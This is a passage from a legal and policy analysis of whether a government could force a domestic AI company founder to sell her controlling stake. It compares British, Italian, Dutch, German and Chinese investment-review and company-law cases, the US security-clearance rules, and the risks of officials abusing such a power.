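| Attainder | Probably fails if Congress condemns her or bars her from the field; uncertain if it only requires a sale | Survives, unless Congress designed it to fit one person |
| Equal protection | Needs a security reason that applies to her and not to similar founders | Survives |
| Free speech | Probably fails if Congress objects to her models' opinions; uncertain if it fears their capabilities | Probably survives if Congress fears their capabilities |
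| Due process | No right to a hearing before Congress; a right to one if officials order the sale | The same |
| Takings | Probably survives, though the government might have to pay for part of her loss | Probably survives; uncertain for control shares with no economic value |

The outcome is hardest to predict if the Keller law guarantees her a full price, leaves her free to work anywhere and does not criticize her conduct. The Supreme Court has struck down only five laws as bills of attainder, most recently in *Brown*. All five imposed legal disabilities on people whom legislators suspected of disloyalty, and none involved a sale at market price. The government would argue that Keller had lost nothing that legislatures traditionally take away as punishment. She would reply that Congress had judged her unfit, without a trial, to control her own company.

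## Laws abroad that reach owners of any nationality

Congress would have to pass a new law to make Keller sell. Britain already has an investment-review law that applies to its own citizens, and Italy has used one on an Italian bank's bid for another Italian bank. These examples show that a government can run this kind of review without a nationality test. But dropping the test has a limited effect on founders, because officials usually still have to wait for an acquisition.

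### The British law

UK Parliament's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021) lets a minister review a deal when "a person gains control" of a company or an asset. The person can be British or foreign. Someone gains control of a company by acquiring a right or interest that does at least one of these things:

- takes their holding of shares or votes above 25 percent, above 50 percent, or up to 75 percent
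- gives them enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company
- lets them materially influence the company's policy, if they could not do so before

Assets include land, equipment, source code and algorithms. If one British AI company bought another's model, the minister could review the purchase even though no shares changed hands.

A buyer who would cross one of the voting or share thresholds needs prior approval if the company does specified work in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Without approval, the purchase is void. The minister can also "call in" a deal that nobody reported, within six months of learning about it and normally within five years of the deal.

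After a call-in, officials have up to 75 working days to assess the deal, or longer if the buyer agrees. The minister then either clears it or makes a final order, which can impose conditions, prohibit the deal or make the buyer undo it. To make an order, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal has created or would create a security risk, and the order must be necessary and proportionate.

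This test is stricter than Section 721's, which requires only credible evidence of what a foreign owner might do. A British court can also review the order itself. According to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*, an owner can argue that the order was illegal, irrational or procedurally unfair, or that it violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

### How British buyers fare

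The UK government often reviews acquirers with links to the UK. In the year to March 2026, it received 1,324 notifications and called in 60 deals. UK-linked acquirers accounted for 72 percent of accepted notifications, 52 percent of call-ins and five of the nine final orders, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). They were linked to 11 of the 17 final orders the year before, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026).

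UK-linked acquirers lead these figures mainly because they do most of the deals, though Clifford Chance takes the figures as evidence that the law isn't aimed at foreigners. Officials called in only about 3 or 4 percent of the deals that UK-linked acquirers notified. According to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026), Chinese investors made 2 percent of notifications but accounted for 30 percent of call-ins, which suggests that officials called in most of their deals. The figures also count some acquirers under more than one country, so a British company with Chinese backers can count as "UK-linked".

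Eight of the nine final orders let the deal go ahead on conditions, such as security checks on staff or a duty to tell the government before taking certain steps. The ninth stopped the materials company Versarien from transferring technology to a Chinese company and a planned joint venture, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025). Nobody had to sell a company they already owned. A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?* (2026) reports one such case in the previous year.

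BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) counts only eight blocked deals since the law took effect in January 2022, all involving buyers with Chinese or Russian links. At least three were forced sales of businesses the buyers already owned: the chip factory Newport Wafer Fab, the broadband company Upp and the chip designer FTDI. British buyers without foreign backers therefore face paperwork and perhaps conditions, but none has yet had to sell.

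A forced sale can take years, as the FTDI case shows. In December 2021, a British company with Chinese state-affiliated investors bought 80.2 percent of FTDI. Officials learned in May 2023 that the buyer had majority control, and the minister called in the deal for review on November 22, the last day of the six-month limit, according to Clifford Chance's *UK High Court upholds NSIA order to divest on national security grounds* (2025). The order to sell came a year later and survived a court challenge. The government approved a new buyer, with conditions, on July 1, 2026, four and a half years after the original purchase.

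### LetterOne and the price of a forced sale

LetterOne is an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, including Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven. In January 2021 it bought Upp, which was building a fiber network in eastern England. The purchase closed almost a year before the British law took effect, but Parliament had allowed ministers to review deals going back to November 2020. In December 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and British sanctions on the founders, the government ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp.

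LetterOne, which had invested £143.7 million in Upp, sold it to Virgin Media O2 in September 2023, reportedly for tens of millions of pounds. The High Court rejected LetterOne's challenge to the order in November 2024, in one of the first tests of the new powers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Firm founded by sanctioned Russians fails to overturn forced sale* (2024).

On appeal, LetterOne contested only compensation, arguing that the European Convention's protection of possessions entitled it to Upp's full market value. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal disagreed. It accepted that an owner who loses property this way is entitled to compensation reasonably proportionate to its value, but held that LetterOne had received this by selling on the open market to a buyer it chose, even though the sale was hurried and the price low. The court also noted that Parliament could have set up a compensation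 scheme but had only given ministers discretion to offer financial help.

LetterOne has taken the case to the UK Supreme Court. The court's *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* (2026) describes the issue as whether the state may take possessions in the public interest without ensuring that the owner recovers their market value. As CMS describes it, the Court of Appeal's reasoning does not depend on LetterOne being foreign. If the ruling stands, a British owner forced to sell would probably bear the same loss.

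### Italy's conditions on a domestic bank merger

Italy's "golden power" lets the government veto corporate deals in strategic sectors or attach conditions to them. Parliament created the current system in 2012, and later changes extended it to banks and to Italian buyers in several sectors, including finance.

In November 2024 UniCredit, a Milan bank, offered about €10 billion in shares for Banco BPM, a smaller bank in the same city. The Italian government approved the bid in April 2025 on several conditions. UniCredit had to leave Russia within nine months, apart from handling payments for Western companies. For five years it could not reduce its ratio of loans to deposits in Italy. It also had to maintain Banco BPM's lending to large projects, and Anima, a fund manager that Banco BPM was buying, had to keep up its investments in Italian securities.

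The condition on Russia is clearly linked to security. The others look more like economic policy. The government was widely thought to prefer a merger between Banco BPM and another Italian bank, Monte dei Paschi di Siena. A review that covers only foreign buyers gives officials fewer chances to choose among domestic companies.

UniCredit sued, and in July 2025 an administrative court in Rome upheld the conditions on Russia and Anima but struck down the condition on project lending and the five-year term of the condition on loans. Two days later the European Commission, which had already approved the merger on competition grounds, warned that Italy's conditions might violate European Union law. A member state may protect its public security when the Commission has approved a merger, but it has to justify the measures it takes. UniCredit withdrew its offer on July 22, blaming the uncertainty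 over the golden power.

In November 2025 the Commission opened formal proceedings against Italy. It objected that the law gave the government too much discretion to intervene in bank deals, including on economic grounds, and overlapped with the European Central Bank's supervision of banks. Italy's government had stopped UniCredit's domestic takeover of Banco BPM without vetoing it, but had not forced any existing owner to sell.

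### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, which carmakers use in huge numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, took control of it in 2019. The Netherlands' general investment-review law of 2023 covers only deals from September 2020 onward, so the government could not use it to undo the takeover.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order covering the chipmaker Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952. For up to a year, Nexperia needed his permission to move assets or operations, transfer intellectual property or replace its managers. He said serious failings in how the company was run threatened Europe's supply of chips and the know-how to make them. The order did not change who owned Nexperia, and its factories kept working.

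A Dutch court went further after Nexperia's senior managers asked it to intervene. On October 1 the Enterprise Chamber, a branch of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. A week later it appointed an outside director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a custodian, who votes them in Wingtech's place.

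The court acted because it found good reason to doubt that Nexperia was being run properly. The managers said Zhang had made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from a Shanghai company he controlled, and had taken away finance staff's authority over the bank accounts when they resisted. The court did not need to find that Wingtech was foreign, that a takeover had just occurred or that anyone had endangered the country.

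Company law therefore allowed a court to remove a founder from his post and suspend an owner's votes six years after the takeover, which investment review could not do. It would have applied in the same way to a Dutch founder. But a court can use this power only if somebody entitled to bring a case shows serious doubts about how the company is run, so it would be much less useful against a founder who runs a company well and alarms only the government. The Dutch were also under foreign pressure. Court papers showed that American officials had told them in June 2025 that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave if Nexperia was to escape US export restrictions on Wingtech.

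China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, and carmakers began to run short of chips. Karremans suspended his order in November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of the company.

The dispute has since spread to courts in both countries. In September, China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reported that a Chinese court had frozen about $318 million in assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch equipment maker. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber restricted Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and told it to withdraw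 some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported that Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China.

The court-appointed officials now plan to ask investors whether they want a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A new majority owner would permanently end Wingtech's control. The officials deny planning to divide the company, though Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest.

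American courts have a narrower version of this power. In 2015 a Delaware judge ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two founders had equal power on the board and could no longer agree on how to run it. One of them later bought the company. That kind of deadlock could not arise if one founder held most of the votes.

### China and the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company that December.

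The Chinese government began examining the deal in January 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. In April the government blocked the purchase on national-security grounds, although the deal had already closed and both buyer and seller were based outside China.

Meta complied. From the start of June it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data created since Meta's purchase. By September Manus was independent again under its original founders,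 according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

China reviewed the deal under rules that cover foreign investment, and Meta was a foreign buyer, so the review was not nationality-neutral. The case matters more for showing how far a state can reach. Moving the company to Singapore changed its legal home, but the founders were still Chinese citizens, and officials could reach them whenever they were in China. Meta also had reason to cooperate, since Chinese advertisers supply roughly a tenth of its revenue.

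An American founder who moved an AI company abroad would be in a similar position in some ways. The founder would still be an American citizen, and the company would probably still depend on American chips, customers and investors. Washington could use all of these to apply pressure, but it would still need a law that let it order the founder to sell. China's law worked because there was a purchase to undo. The founders of Manus got their company back, and China forced Meta, which is controlled by its American founder, Mark Zuckerberg, to give up an AI business on security grounds.

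### Owners who keep the shares they have

CFIUS can act only on a covered transaction, and nearly all the foreign review laws have an equivalent requirement. Suppose a British citizen founded an AI company in London in 2015 and has held 60 percent of its shares and votes ever since. The minister can't call in her ownership under the 2021 act, because she has acquired nothing during the period it covers. Becoming reckless or falling out with the government would not count as an acquisition.

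A founder could come under the UK law by increasing her voting power. In 2025 the investment company Delin Ventures raised its stake in the chip designer Agile Analog from below 75 percent to above it. The UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025) treated this as gaining control, even though Delin was already a shareholder. A founder who receives new high-vote shares before a stock-market listing could cross a voting threshold in the same way. In Britain, unlike in the United States, that could expose even a citizen to review.

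The minister would then have power over the new shares but much less over the old ones, because a final order has to address the risk that the acquisition created. For example, Nexperia owned 14 percent of Newport Wafer Fab before it bought the other 86 percent in 2021. In 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the factory, which undid the purchase and left the earlier stake alone. A minister might still attach conditions that affect the whole company, such as limits on who can see its code, if the new shares made those conditions necessary.

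The British definition of an acquisition is broad. One order in the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) concerned a company that gained control of a battery storage site when the energy regulator granted it a license. Read literally, the act might cover a founder who takes the first shares in a new company, since her holding rises from nothing to 100 percent. But an empty company is hard to describe as a security risk, and the five-year limit would normally start the day she took the shares. Even this broad definition does not give the minister a general power to review owners who keep their existing holdings.

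A few laws abroad let a government intervene in a company without a new purchase. Italy's golden power covers certain company decisions and agreements as well as purchases. In 2023, after shareholders of the tire maker Pirelli renewed an agreement on how to run the company, the government used this power to limit the influence of Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned company, over Pirelli's management. Sinochem kept its 37 percent stake. The Dutch order on Nexperia didn't depend on a new purchase either, but it restricted only what the company could do.

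Germany has the clearest exception. In 2022 its parliament amended an energy-security law so that the government can put a company running critical energy infrastructure under a trustee if the company might otherwise fail to do its job and endanger supplies. As a last resort, the government can expropriate the company and pay compensation. The law requires neither a foreign owner nor a recent purchase, though the government's best-known use of it was to take control of the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, in September 2022. A similar law for AI could reach a founder who had held the same shares since starting the company, but the German law covers only energy.

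## Whether a founder's character could justify removal, and whether a sale would achieve it

Germany's energy law applies when a company might fail to maintain supply. A similar law for AI would need a different trigger, because people who worry about a founder usually fear that she will misuse the technology, not that she will fail to deliver it. The government would have to explain why it distrusted a particular American. It would also have to end her control over the company's models, which a sale of her shares might not do.

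### Malevolence as a legal ground

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues for keeping malevolent people out of very powerful positions, including the leadership of AI projects. It focuses on Machiavellianism (manipulating others with no regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People with these traits tend to take more risks and may be more willing to make threats. Someone like this in charge of an advanced AI system might ignore signs that it was unsafe, or use it to seize power permanently.

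Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop reliable tests for these traits, and want governments and companies to use them when choosing leaders. They do not propose forced sales, and they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to several broader harms "fairly weak".

This plan suits founders badly because nobody appoints them. A board can ask an applicant for chief executive to take a test, but Ruth Keller, the imaginary founder with 53 percent of the votes, never applied for her job. A test could be used against her only if Congress made malevolence a ground for a forced sale and an official or judge found that she met the definition. A later essay, *What is malevolence?*, defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, other people's well-being. That definition may be useful to psychologists, but a court would struggle to apply it because many people have this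 attitude to some degree, and a person can have it without ever acting on it.

CFIUS also considers an owner's intentions, but it infers them largely from ties to a foreign state. In the Grindr case, officials could rely on China's power over Kunlun without knowing what its chairman wanted. Officials can usually prove such ties from passports, shareholder registers and foreign statutes, and an owner cannot hide them by making a good impression in an interview.

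Evidence of character is much less reliable. Most tests for malevolent traits are questionnaires or interviews, and Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a clever person can lie in them. Former colleagues are harder to manipulate, but a founder may have fooled some of them and made enemies of others. Brain scans might help, but only after a lot more research. Malevolent people with the best self-control are probably the most dangerous and the least likely to have a diagnosis or a criminal record.

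Even a good test would flag mostly harmless people, because very dangerous people are rare. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 executives are dangerous, and a test correctly classifies 90% of both the dangerous and the harmless. It would flag 27 dangerous executives and 97 harmless ones, so more than three-quarters of those flagged would be harmless. A company might accept that error rate when turning down job applicants, but it is far too high to justify taking away someone's company.

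People who know a founder well can also disagree about her. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had much better access to him than a government official would have. Yet a law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal.

### Conduct as a substitute for foreign ties

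Officials could rely more safely on what a founder has done than on her character. She might have lied to safety inspectors, hidden a serious accident, or released a model after her staff documented that it was dangerous. Emails, test results and sworn testimony can prove such acts, and a founder can answer a specific accusation more easily than a claim about her personality.

American banking law already works in roughly this way. Regulators can stop a person from buying control of a bank if they doubt that person's integrity. They can also ban a controlling shareholder from taking part in a bank's affairs or voting for its directors. To impose a ban, they must show misconduct, such as a violation of law or an unsafe practice, and some resulting harm or gain. They must also show personal dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The shareholder can demand a hearing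 and then appeal to a federal court.

Casino regulators go further and judge character directly. In Nevada, anyone regulators find unsuitable may not keep voting shares in a casino company. Steve Wynn, the American co-founder of Wynn Resorts, sold all his shares in March 2018 while regulators in Nevada and Massachusetts investigated allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. No regulator had ordered the sale, but his continued ownership could have put the company's licenses at risk.

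A bank needs a charter and a casino needs a license, so owners in both industries know from the start that regulators will judge them. An AI company needs no comparable permission. Congress could create a licensing system with a fitness test, but applying the test to new owners would be easier to defend than applying it to someone like Keller, who built her company before the test existed.

### Who needs a clearance

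The United States does judge its own citizens on national-security grounds when it decides who may see classified information. A company needs a clearance for this, as do its employees. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance, so a government agency or a contractor that is already cleared must sponsor it. The company must have a record of integrity and lawful conduct and must not be under too much foreign influence. The agency in charge, usually the Defense Department, must also judge that the company does not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests". Unlike the CFIUS test, this last condition does not require a foreign person.

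The company's senior manager, the official who runs security, and the official who watches for insider threats must always hold clearances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* also covers anyone who holds a majority of the stock or can influence the company's management. Keller owns only a tenth of her company's stock, but her votes would bring her under this rule. The agency can then require her to get a clearance or let the company exclude her from classified information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 95.18 Key personnel* sets a similar rule for companies that the commission oversees.

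Officials judge individuals under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which list 13 areas of concern, including allegiance, foreign influence, personal conduct, debts, drug use, psychological conditions, crime and the handling of protected information. Officials are supposed to consider the whole person, including how serious and recent any misconduct was and whether the person has changed. They may not hold mental health counseling alone against anyone.

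The clearance guidelines treat foreign ties more strictly than CFIUS does. A citizen's relatives abroad can count against her application if they expose her to pressure. Officials must also resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so an applicant can be denied even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

Congress could not safely copy that standard into a law on forced sales. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that nobody has a right to a security clearance, which gives access to the government's secrets. But a founder already owns her shares, so the government needs a better reason than doubt to take them away.

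The best-known clearance case shows how badly a judgment of character can go. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission refused to restore the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. A review board had found him loyal, but the commission cited "fundamental defects" in his character as well as his associations with Communists. He had also made powerful enemies by opposing a rushed program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

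Officials also look at most people less closely once they have a clearance. The Pentagon's vetting agency, DCSA, says in its guidance *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) that contractors' employees no longer go through periodic reinvestigations. They submit an updated questionnaire every five years, and between questionnaires, automated checks look for warning signs such as arrests. This system can catch a debt or a criminal charge, but it would be unlikely to reveal that a founder had become reckless about AI.

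### How a company works around an uncleared founder

To exclude an owner or officer, the company's board passes a resolution stating that the person will not have access to classified information. The resolution must also state that the person "does not occupy a position" that would let them harm the company's classified work. A board could honestly say this about a passive investor, but Keller's board would find it difficult because she could replace most of its members.

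Keller also could not remain the company's senior manager for security purposes without a clearance, because the regulations do not let that official hand accountability to a subordinate. The company could give the role to someone else, as long as that person was really in charge. It could also move its government business into a subsidiary with its own cleared managers, if the agency agreed to exclude the parent company.

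In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, held a top-secret clearance but lacked further authorizations that about 400 SpaceX employees had. According to Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret*, the company's lawyers had advised against applying for them because officials would have asked Musk about his contacts with foreign officials and his past drug use. The Daily Beast reported that he could not enter the classified facilities of Starshield, SpaceX's satellite business for government customers, or find out what some SpaceX rockets were carrying.

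Musk still ran the company and could decide how much to invest in Starshield and who would lead it, even though his employees could not tell him everything it did. Restricting access protects secrets but does little to reduce a founder's power over technology the company develops itself. Keller would not need a clearance to see her own company's models unless the government had classified them.

### How much leverage the clearance system gives

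The government can revoke a company's clearance if the company cannot or will not protect secrets. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Under a milder measure, called invalidation, the company cannot win new classified contracts but can continue existing ones if the customer agrees. Neither measure changes who owns the company's shares.

The threat therefore depends on how much the company needs classified work. According to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*, Anthropic said in its lawsuit that government retaliation could cost it billions. That is far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth, and most of the damage would have come from other customers leaving. An AI company that sells mainly to businesses and consumers could give up classified work and keep its founder.

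A company also has less bargaining power when the government can switch to a rival. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI were taking on Pentagon work alongside Anthropic. By June 2026 the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). But by finding other suppliers the Pentagon had used most of its leverage, and Anthropic's founders were still in charge.

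SpaceX depends on the government much more. About a fifth of its revenue comes from US government business, according to AllMind's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*. But the government also depends on SpaceX. After a public quarrel with Musk in June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and reportedly concluded that most were too important to end. A founder may be safest from this kind of pressure when the company is hardest to replace, which is also when officials would worry most about the founder's character.

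### What a founder keeps after selling

Even a forced sale might leave a founder with much of her power. Keller has several kinds of control over her company, and selling her shares would end only some of them:

| What Keller has | Whether a sale ends it | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and profits | Yes | Nothing, if the buyer pays in full |
| Votes | Yes, unless the buyer votes as she wishes | A check on the buyer's debts and ties to her |
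| Her job as chief executive | No | A decision by the new board |
| Access to models and computers | No | New passwords and a search for hidden access and copies |
| The loyalty of her staff | No | Time, and managers they trust |

A new owner would have good reasons to keep Keller as chief executive. When it filed for a stock-market listing, SpaceX called Musk the "driving force" behind its growth and warned that losing him could significantly disrupt its management, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Someone who had just paid $24 billion for control of Keller's company might see her the same way. The government would then have changed the company's owner but left Keller in charge of its models.

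Congress could prevent this by barring Keller from office, but that would strengthen her attainder claim. A regulator could avoid that problem by issuing the ban after a hearing, as bank regulators do.

A sale order would also have to address technical access separately, as the HieFo order and the TikTok law did. An AI model is easier to copy than a chip factory. Keller's engineers could check who had downloaded the model's weights, but if she had built the security system herself, they might not find every copy.

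The time allowed for a sale creates another risk. A deadline of 270 days makes sense for a foreign owner who mainly wants a good price. If officials believed that Keller might misuse a dangerous model, the same deadline would leave her in charge for nine months with a new grievance against the government. They would have to limit her access immediately, and those limits might have removed much of the danger by the time the sale closed.

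After the sale, Keller could also start another company. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but it makes an exception for owners who sell their stake in a business. A buyer could therefore ask Keller to promise not to compete. She might refuse, and a law that forced her to agree would raise the attainder problem again.

### What happens if the staff leave

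Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is the best evidence of how much a founder's power can depend on the staff. He held no shares, and the board had the legal right to dismiss him. After it did, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Employees can also take much of a company's value with them when they leave. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of the AI start-up Inflection and most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models. The investors still owned Inflection, but the company stopped trying to build the most advanced models.

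jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, uses this dependence on staff to argue against a government takeover. The writer, who used to work at a leading AI laboratory, says that much of what makes such a laboratory successful is unwritten knowledge about which experiments to run and how to fix a failing one. Officials can seize computers and code, but they can't make researchers stay or work hard. In the essay's imagined case, the government forces a company to retrain its model against the staff's wishes. Work slows, three or four senior researchers leave within a month, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

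The argument is plausible, but it rests on experience and a thought experiment rather than data about departures. The fight over Claude did not start such a collapse at Anthropic, which was preparing to go public by the fall of 2026. But the government had not taken over the company or made it retrain Claude, so the argument has not really been tested. A sale to a private buyer might also upset researchers less than a government takeover, especially if the buyer kept the research leaders and the company's safety rules.

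If the aim is only to keep a dangerous founder away from a powerful model, it may not matter that the company falls behind. It matters much more if the government wants to go on using the technology, or if the researchers follow the founder to a new company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that China's government can take over a laboratory more easily than Washington can, but that the laboratory could still fall behind if its best researchers left.

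The staff's leverage may not last. jhallard points out that AI companies are trying to automate their own research. A laboratory that depends on 15 executives and a lot of automated work would be much easier to take over than one that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers. But the researchers' ability to walk out also restrains the founder, so losing it to automation would make a bad founder more dangerous as well as easier to remove.

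### How officials could abuse the power

A President who could remove unfit founders could use that power against critics. Nearly every founder has broken a promise, taken a large risk or said something alarming about AI, so officials could find evidence of bad character in almost any of them. They could then approve a friendly buyer and reject the others. In the TikTok sale, the President approved a group that included Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is one of his political allies. Removing one founder would probably make most others more careful about what they said.

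Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that public ownership of AI companies, including minority stakes, would make officials "determine which firms deserve support" and would endanger speech as well as competition. His warning applies even more directly to forced sales, in which officials would decide who may own a company. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

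Recent uses of the clearance system give the objection some support. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims about fraud in the 2020 election. The same order suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the company where Krebs was an executive. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the order. That August the administration revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. Improve the News' *Trump Revokes Security Clearances of 37 Intelligence Officials* reports that Republicans argued the officials had misused intelligence for political ends, while Democrats replied that the revocations were themselves political.

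Officials have also treated distrust of an American company as a security reason. The government defended its risk designation of Anthropic partly by citing a breakdown of trust between the company and the Pentagon, according to MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*. Trust can break down because a supplier is unreliable or because it publicly disagrees with the government, and judges in San Francisco and Washington reached opposite conclusions about which had happened.

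Concern about malevolent leaders is also a reason against giving the government this power. Althaus and Baumann's main historical examples are dictators, and they warn that a government could falsely label its opponents psychopaths. A law on unfit founders would help a malevolent President gain control of the most powerful AI systems and give them to loyal owners.

### The lack of a check on founders

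Leaving founders alone has risks too, because some of them answer to almost nobody inside their companies. SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk's ten-vote shares let him elect a majority of the board, and he could also choose the remaining directors as long as he held most of the combined votes. The company also planned to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. Ordinary shareholders who think he is behaving recklessly can sell their shares but cannot replace him.

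Founders face outside checks from customers, who can leave, courts, which can award damages, and prosecutors, who can bring charges. Most of these work after the harm, which would be too late if someone used an AI model to cause a catastrophe. The government can sometimes act earlier. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of a reported way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review argues that officials and companies improvised this decision, and that it remains unclear who has the authority to delay or restrict a model.

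The lack of a check on founders is therefore a good argument for clear rules on testing and releasing models, which would apply whatever a founder's character, but a weaker one for forced sales. Removal makes most sense when a founder has shown she will evade the rules, for example by lying to inspectors or secretly running a model that the government has ordered her to shut down.

### Safeguards

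A law limited to conduct of that kind would be harder to abuse than one about malevolence or "unacceptable risk", because officials would have to prove a particular act. But they would usually have to wait until the founder had done something wrong, whereas CFIUS does not. With a dangerous enough model, the first wrong act could be disastrous. Congress could reduce that risk by making it an offense to obstruct a safety inspection, so that officials could act before anyone used the model to do harm.

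Who decides matters at least as much as the criteria. A President could pressure an ordinary agency, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. A federal judge would be more independent. In antitrust cases the government already must persuade a judge before breaking up a company, but this can take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not rule on remedies until September 2025, when he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

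A judge could deal with an urgent danger by suspending Keller's access to the models and giving her votes to a custodian, as the Dutch court did at Nexperia. She would get both back if the government lost the case. A forced sale is much harder to reverse, so it should come only after a full hearing. If some of the evidence were classified, Keller's lawyer could get a clearance and challenge it in a closed courtroom, as lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay have done. That would be better than the short unclassified summary that owners get from CFIUS.

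Guaranteeing a fair price would keep officials from ruining a founder financially, but it would do little to protect critics. A President who wanted Keller gone might be happy for a private buyer to pay her in full. The guarantee would be a stronger deterrent if the Treasury had to cover any shortfall below an independent valuation, because Congress would then have to approve the money.

Limits on buyers could do more to remove the temptation. Congress could require Keller to sell her high-vote shares in small blocks on the stock market, and convert them into ordinary shares when she sold them. No single buyer would then get a controlling stake that officials could steer toward an ally. Keller would lose the extra $4 billion that a buyer might have paid for control. The new shareholders could still choose directors who kept her as chief executive, unless the judge had also barred her from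 the job.
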